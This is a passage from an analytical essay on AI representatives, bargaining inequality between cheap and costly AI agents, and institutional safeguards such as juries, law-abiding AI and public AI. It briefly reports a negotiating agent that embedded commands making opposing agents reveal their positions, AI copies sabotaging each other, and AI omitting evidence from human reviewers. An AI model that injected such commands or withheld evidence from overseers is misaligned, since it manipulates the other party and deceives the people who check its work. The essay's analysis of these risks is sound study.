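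Large companies can already hire better lawyers than most people can, and Kulveit expects AI to make this imbalance worse. Today a company's thinking on a problem is often only as good as that of the best person working on it, and another person can sometimes outwit that person. With AI, the company could buy better thinking by paying for more computing, and he expects a cheap representative to lose to an expensive one. He admits that this isn't certain. There is no theory of how differences in thinking power affect a bargain, and his group had to cut its experiments on the subject to almost nothing for lack of money.

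Giving everyone a representative would not close this gap, because Tolland could still have better agents and a thousand times as many. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes between whether people have agents at all, how good the agents are, and how many they have.

Kulveit's last point is that even if Tolland's AI systems were no cleverer than anybody else's, they could share information and follow one plan, while people's representatives would serve people who want different things. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others, also doubts that even perfectly loyal representatives would solve such coordination problems in people's favour.

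Suppose Tolland tells 400 small hauliers that it will now pay them after ninety days. If they all refused its loads for a week, it would have to give in. But a haulier who refuses alone just loses the work to the other 399, so each AI representative correctly advises its client to accept, and all the hauliers end up worse off.

However, AI could also make it easier for the hauliers to act together. Each representative could promise to refuse Tolland's loads only if at least 350 others did the same, so that nobody had to go first. They could also pool their money. If each haulier can spend £240 a year on his representative and Tolland can spend £100,000 on the dispute, the hauliers together have £96,000, nearly as much as Tolland. But the law might stop them, because competition authorities often treat a joint refusal by independent businesses as a cartel. Tolland's own systems may also have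 trouble cooperating, as did the copies that sabotaged each other's work. So the hauliers' prospects probably depend more on whether they can act together than on how clever each representative is.

### Whether the better model wins

Several experiments have tested how much a person loses by having the weaker AI. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which AI agents traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained over Slack with $100 each, and nobody could approve or stop a deal.

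Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so people with the weaker model lost roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Part of the gap may have come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than bargaining harder.

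Participants whose agent got them worse deals hardly noticed. On average, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a real preference. But participants had seen the results of all four markets before they answered, whereas an ordinary customer sees only one deal and would find it even harder to tell that a better agent could have got more.

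Being represented by a weak model may cost sellers more than buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and property. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When a weak model bought from a strong one, it paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer would have. When a weak model sold to a strong one, it received 7% to 14% less than a strong seller would have. The hauliers sell to Tolland, and most people live by selling their work, so they may lose more from weak representation than buyers would, though the experiment did not test wage bargaining.

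The weakest models also made basic mistakes. One exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for the strong model, DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents revealed that they had plenty of money and then paid more than the list price. All these models are now old, and even a cheap representative today would probably avoid most of these errors.

Skilful instructions can matter even when both sides have the same model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which every contestant used GPT-4o-mini and only the written instructions differed. The agents held more than 180,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Friendly agents reached more deals, while domineering ones got more out of the deals they reached. One of the agents that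 won most for itself put commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Its creator worked for a company that provides AI negotiation for large corporations.

In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference. This may be because Anthropic's employees mentioned a style in a short interview, while the contestants had days to refine and test their instructions. That much effort is practical for a firm that negotiates every day, but not for someone who sells one house in twenty years. But instructions are easy to copy, so every house seller in the country could use the same good set.

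The more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When they compared two OpenAI models, the more capable one got the larger share of the gains. But when the companies' best models negotiated with each other, Alibaba's kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, while Google's kept 48%. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it bargained.

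A person with a modest model might therefore hold out against a more capable one. But Tolland could try several models on thousands of contracts and keep whichever did best, or it could use a program built only for bargaining. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that such programs won more than either people or leading language models, although the other players often rejected their offers.

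Of the factors Liang and Xu varied, patience mattered most, explaining 90% of the variation that their design produced in how the gains were split. Both agents were told how much each side would lose by waiting. A haulier whose rent is due on Friday needs a quick deal. His representative could bargain as if he could wait, but the bluff would fail if Tolland had seen his accounts.

These experiments support a weaker premise than Kulveit's. The side with the better AI usually gains, but in Project Deal and Zhu's study it typically gained between 1% and 14% of the price. Differences of that size would still add up for someone whose representative made all his deals. None of the experiments tested the case that worries Kulveit, where a cheap agent faces a company that spent a thousand times as much on the same negotiation.

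### Where a better negotiator gains little

If a shop charges everyone the price on the label, even the best AI representative can only recommend a different shop. Fixed prices therefore protect people with weak representatives, but only while firms keep to them. A firm that can tell when a customer's representative is weak has a reason to drop fixed prices and quote each customer a different price.

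Courts also limit the advantage, because a judge decides on the law and the evidence rather than just picking a point between two offers. British law, for instance, lets a haulier charge a business customer interest on a late payment at eight percentage points above the Bank of England's rate. Many small firms never claim it, because claiming takes time and may annoy the customer. A representative could do the paperwork, but Tolland's AI could still find more arguments, file more appeals and make the case last longer than the haulier can afford.

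A representative can't help someone if the other side won't deal with it. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) explain that online platforms can now block or slow down people's agents, often secretly. Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI company, over such access, and the court seems to be moving towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be free to send an agent, and that platforms should disclose how they treat agents and restrict them only to prevent concrete harm. Such rules would let the haulier's representative into Tolland's booking system, but they would not make that representative as good as Tolland's own.

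Some protection is easy to provide. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the best models never did. A simple program that checked the arithmetic before anyone signed would have caught these contracts.

No representative can get more for its client than the other side would lose by walking away. In the bargaining example, even a perfect representative would get people only 10, when they once got 40 without one. The same reader of Greenblatt's post asked what the representative of a worker hopelessly outclassed by robots is supposed to do. It would have to rely on things that don't depend on his work, such as his vote, property and legal rights, which protect him only as well as institutions uphold them.

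### A state that has to strengthen its citizens

Kulveit's best guess is that people also need something like a state whose aim is to empower them. In his illustration, once individuals, corporations and states each have a third of the power, a state that sides with its citizens forms a two-thirds majority with them. If it sides with the corporations instead, the citizens have only their own third against the other two.

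A country's constitution could commit the government to making citizens stronger. Before passing a law, the government might have to publish how the law would affect people's ability to refuse, organise and leave, and a court could strike down laws that weakened that ability. The main problem is that a state that no longer needs its citizens has little reason to strengthen them. "Stronger" is also so vague that a government could claim free entertainment empowers people.

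Courts have always needed others to carry out their orders. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used soldiers to keep nine Black pupils out of a school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered that they could attend. President Eisenhower sent the army to protect them. The court prevailed because the president backed it and the soldiers obeyed him. If AI ran the army and police, a court could enforce an order against the president only if the AI would follow that order despite his objections and he could not retrain it alone. Citizens would have a better chance of getting such a system built while the president still needed human soldiers, because later he would have to agree to be restrained.

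### Decisions that only people may make

The law could also reserve some decisions for people, such as sending someone to prison, refusing a benefit or starting a war. Organisations would then still need people who could say no. But the person in charge may approve everything, like Tolland's purchasing manager.

Judges can sometimes reject a company's claim that its software only informs a decision someone else makes. European data protection law restricts important decisions that a computer makes without any real human involvement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it.

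Juries give people more real power than a signature does. Twelve people hear the evidence themselves and discuss it in private, and English judges have been unable to punish jurors for their verdict since 1670. Jurors also come from the whole population, so a state with juries needs the cooperation of ordinary people, not just a few officials. A jury could decide whether to imprison a protester, but juries are too slow to make the 40,000 decisions that Tolland's systems make in a week.

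Someone would have to check that people were really making the decisions. An inspector could plant bad recommendations to see whether people rejected them, but an organisation that controlled the AI writing these recommendations could make all the bad ones obvious. Jurors can at least tell whether anyone overruled them, but they would find it harder to notice that an AI had left something out of the evidence.

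### AI that obeys the law before its owner

Instead of keeping people in these jobs, the law could require AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the person or company they work for. If Tolland's directors told their payment system to falsify the dates on invoices, it would refuse, as an honest clerk would. This could make up for some of the refusals lost when AI replaces human staff, while barely slowing the work.

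An AI that applies the law would have to do more than look up rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares an AI model to a judge, because both apply patterns from past cases to new ones and both need values to choose when several answers fit. Whoever trains the model therefore influences how it interprets the law. If one supplier's model ran the tax office, the police and most large companies, its interpretation could take effect in all of them before a human judge had considered it.

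A government could exploit this kind of AI by changing the law. The reader who thought representatives would come too late also feared that a government might reasonably insist that every representative obey its laws before anything else, and then rewrite those laws to give itself complete control. A parliament or court that the government could not overrule would make this harder. Obeying the law also would not prevent the neglect that people have most reason to expect, because most of it would be legal, as it would be if Tolland closed a depot or stopped using small hauliers.

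Inspectors would have to check that firms were using the law-abiding system and not one more willing to follow illegal orders. Other firms could help enforce this. For example, if banks' agents refused to move money for any agent that could not prove which system it was, Tolland would find it hard to use an illegal one. This works best if the banks buy their AI from different suppliers.

### Shares in the companies that own the AI

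Shares in AI companies could replace lost wages, though it would be difficult to spread ownership in a way that lasts. Greenblatt supports redistributing wealth but thinks campaigning for it now would achieve less than working on AI representatives.

In 1992 Russia tried to spread ownership of state companies quickly by starting to give every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into funds that failed, and a small number of owners built up large holdings. Alaska keeps part of its oil revenue in a public fund, and since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend based on residency rather than on shares that people could sell. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year.

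Shares that people can sell may end up with the rich, while a fund that nobody can sell depends on the government. Owning shares also gives people little control unless they act together. AI representatives could be especially useful here, because they could read every company's accounts and vote millions of small holdings as a bloc.

A share is a claim that somebody has to enforce. If the company's AI kept the register of shareholders and the state's AI handled complaints about it, an owner whose name disappeared from the register might have no way to prove she had ever been on it. Several independent bodies could keep copies to make secret changes difficult, but those bodies could not make the company pay its shareholders if the courts and police were on the company's side.

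### Public AI

A state could give every citizen a good AI representative, much as it provides public libraries. Kulveit thinks there might be some minimum for everyone. If the service cost £20 a month for each of 50 million adults, the total would be £12 billion a year. But people often need help against the state, and someone appealing against the loss of a benefit would depend on an adviser that the government paid for and could retrain.

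A state can pay for its own opponents, as it does with public defenders. Since 1963, American states have had to provide a lawyer for anyone who faces a serious criminal charge and cannot afford one. These lawyers win cases against the state that pays them, but many have far too many clients because legislatures underfund them. A government could similarly weaken the AI it provides to citizens, by leaving them with a model three years out of date while its own departments used the newest.

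If AI companies had to let other firms retrain their models, the state could pay for representatives without running them, and citizens could choose between suppliers. One reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out that this would not stop AI companies from keeping their best models for themselves. Greenblatt would also press companies to release new models more often, which would narrow the gap between the models they keep and the ones they release.

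The reader who feared that governments would rewrite the laws expected everyone in power to try to dismantle such a scheme. Another answered that the powerful are not a single group, and that some of them would defend it for their own reasons. This is plausible while power remains spread among rival parties, companies and countries. Independent testers could then give the same difficult cases to the citizens' AI and the government's AI and publish how the answers differ. The testers would need AI too, but a newspaper or an opposition party that distrusted them could repeat the test with a different model.
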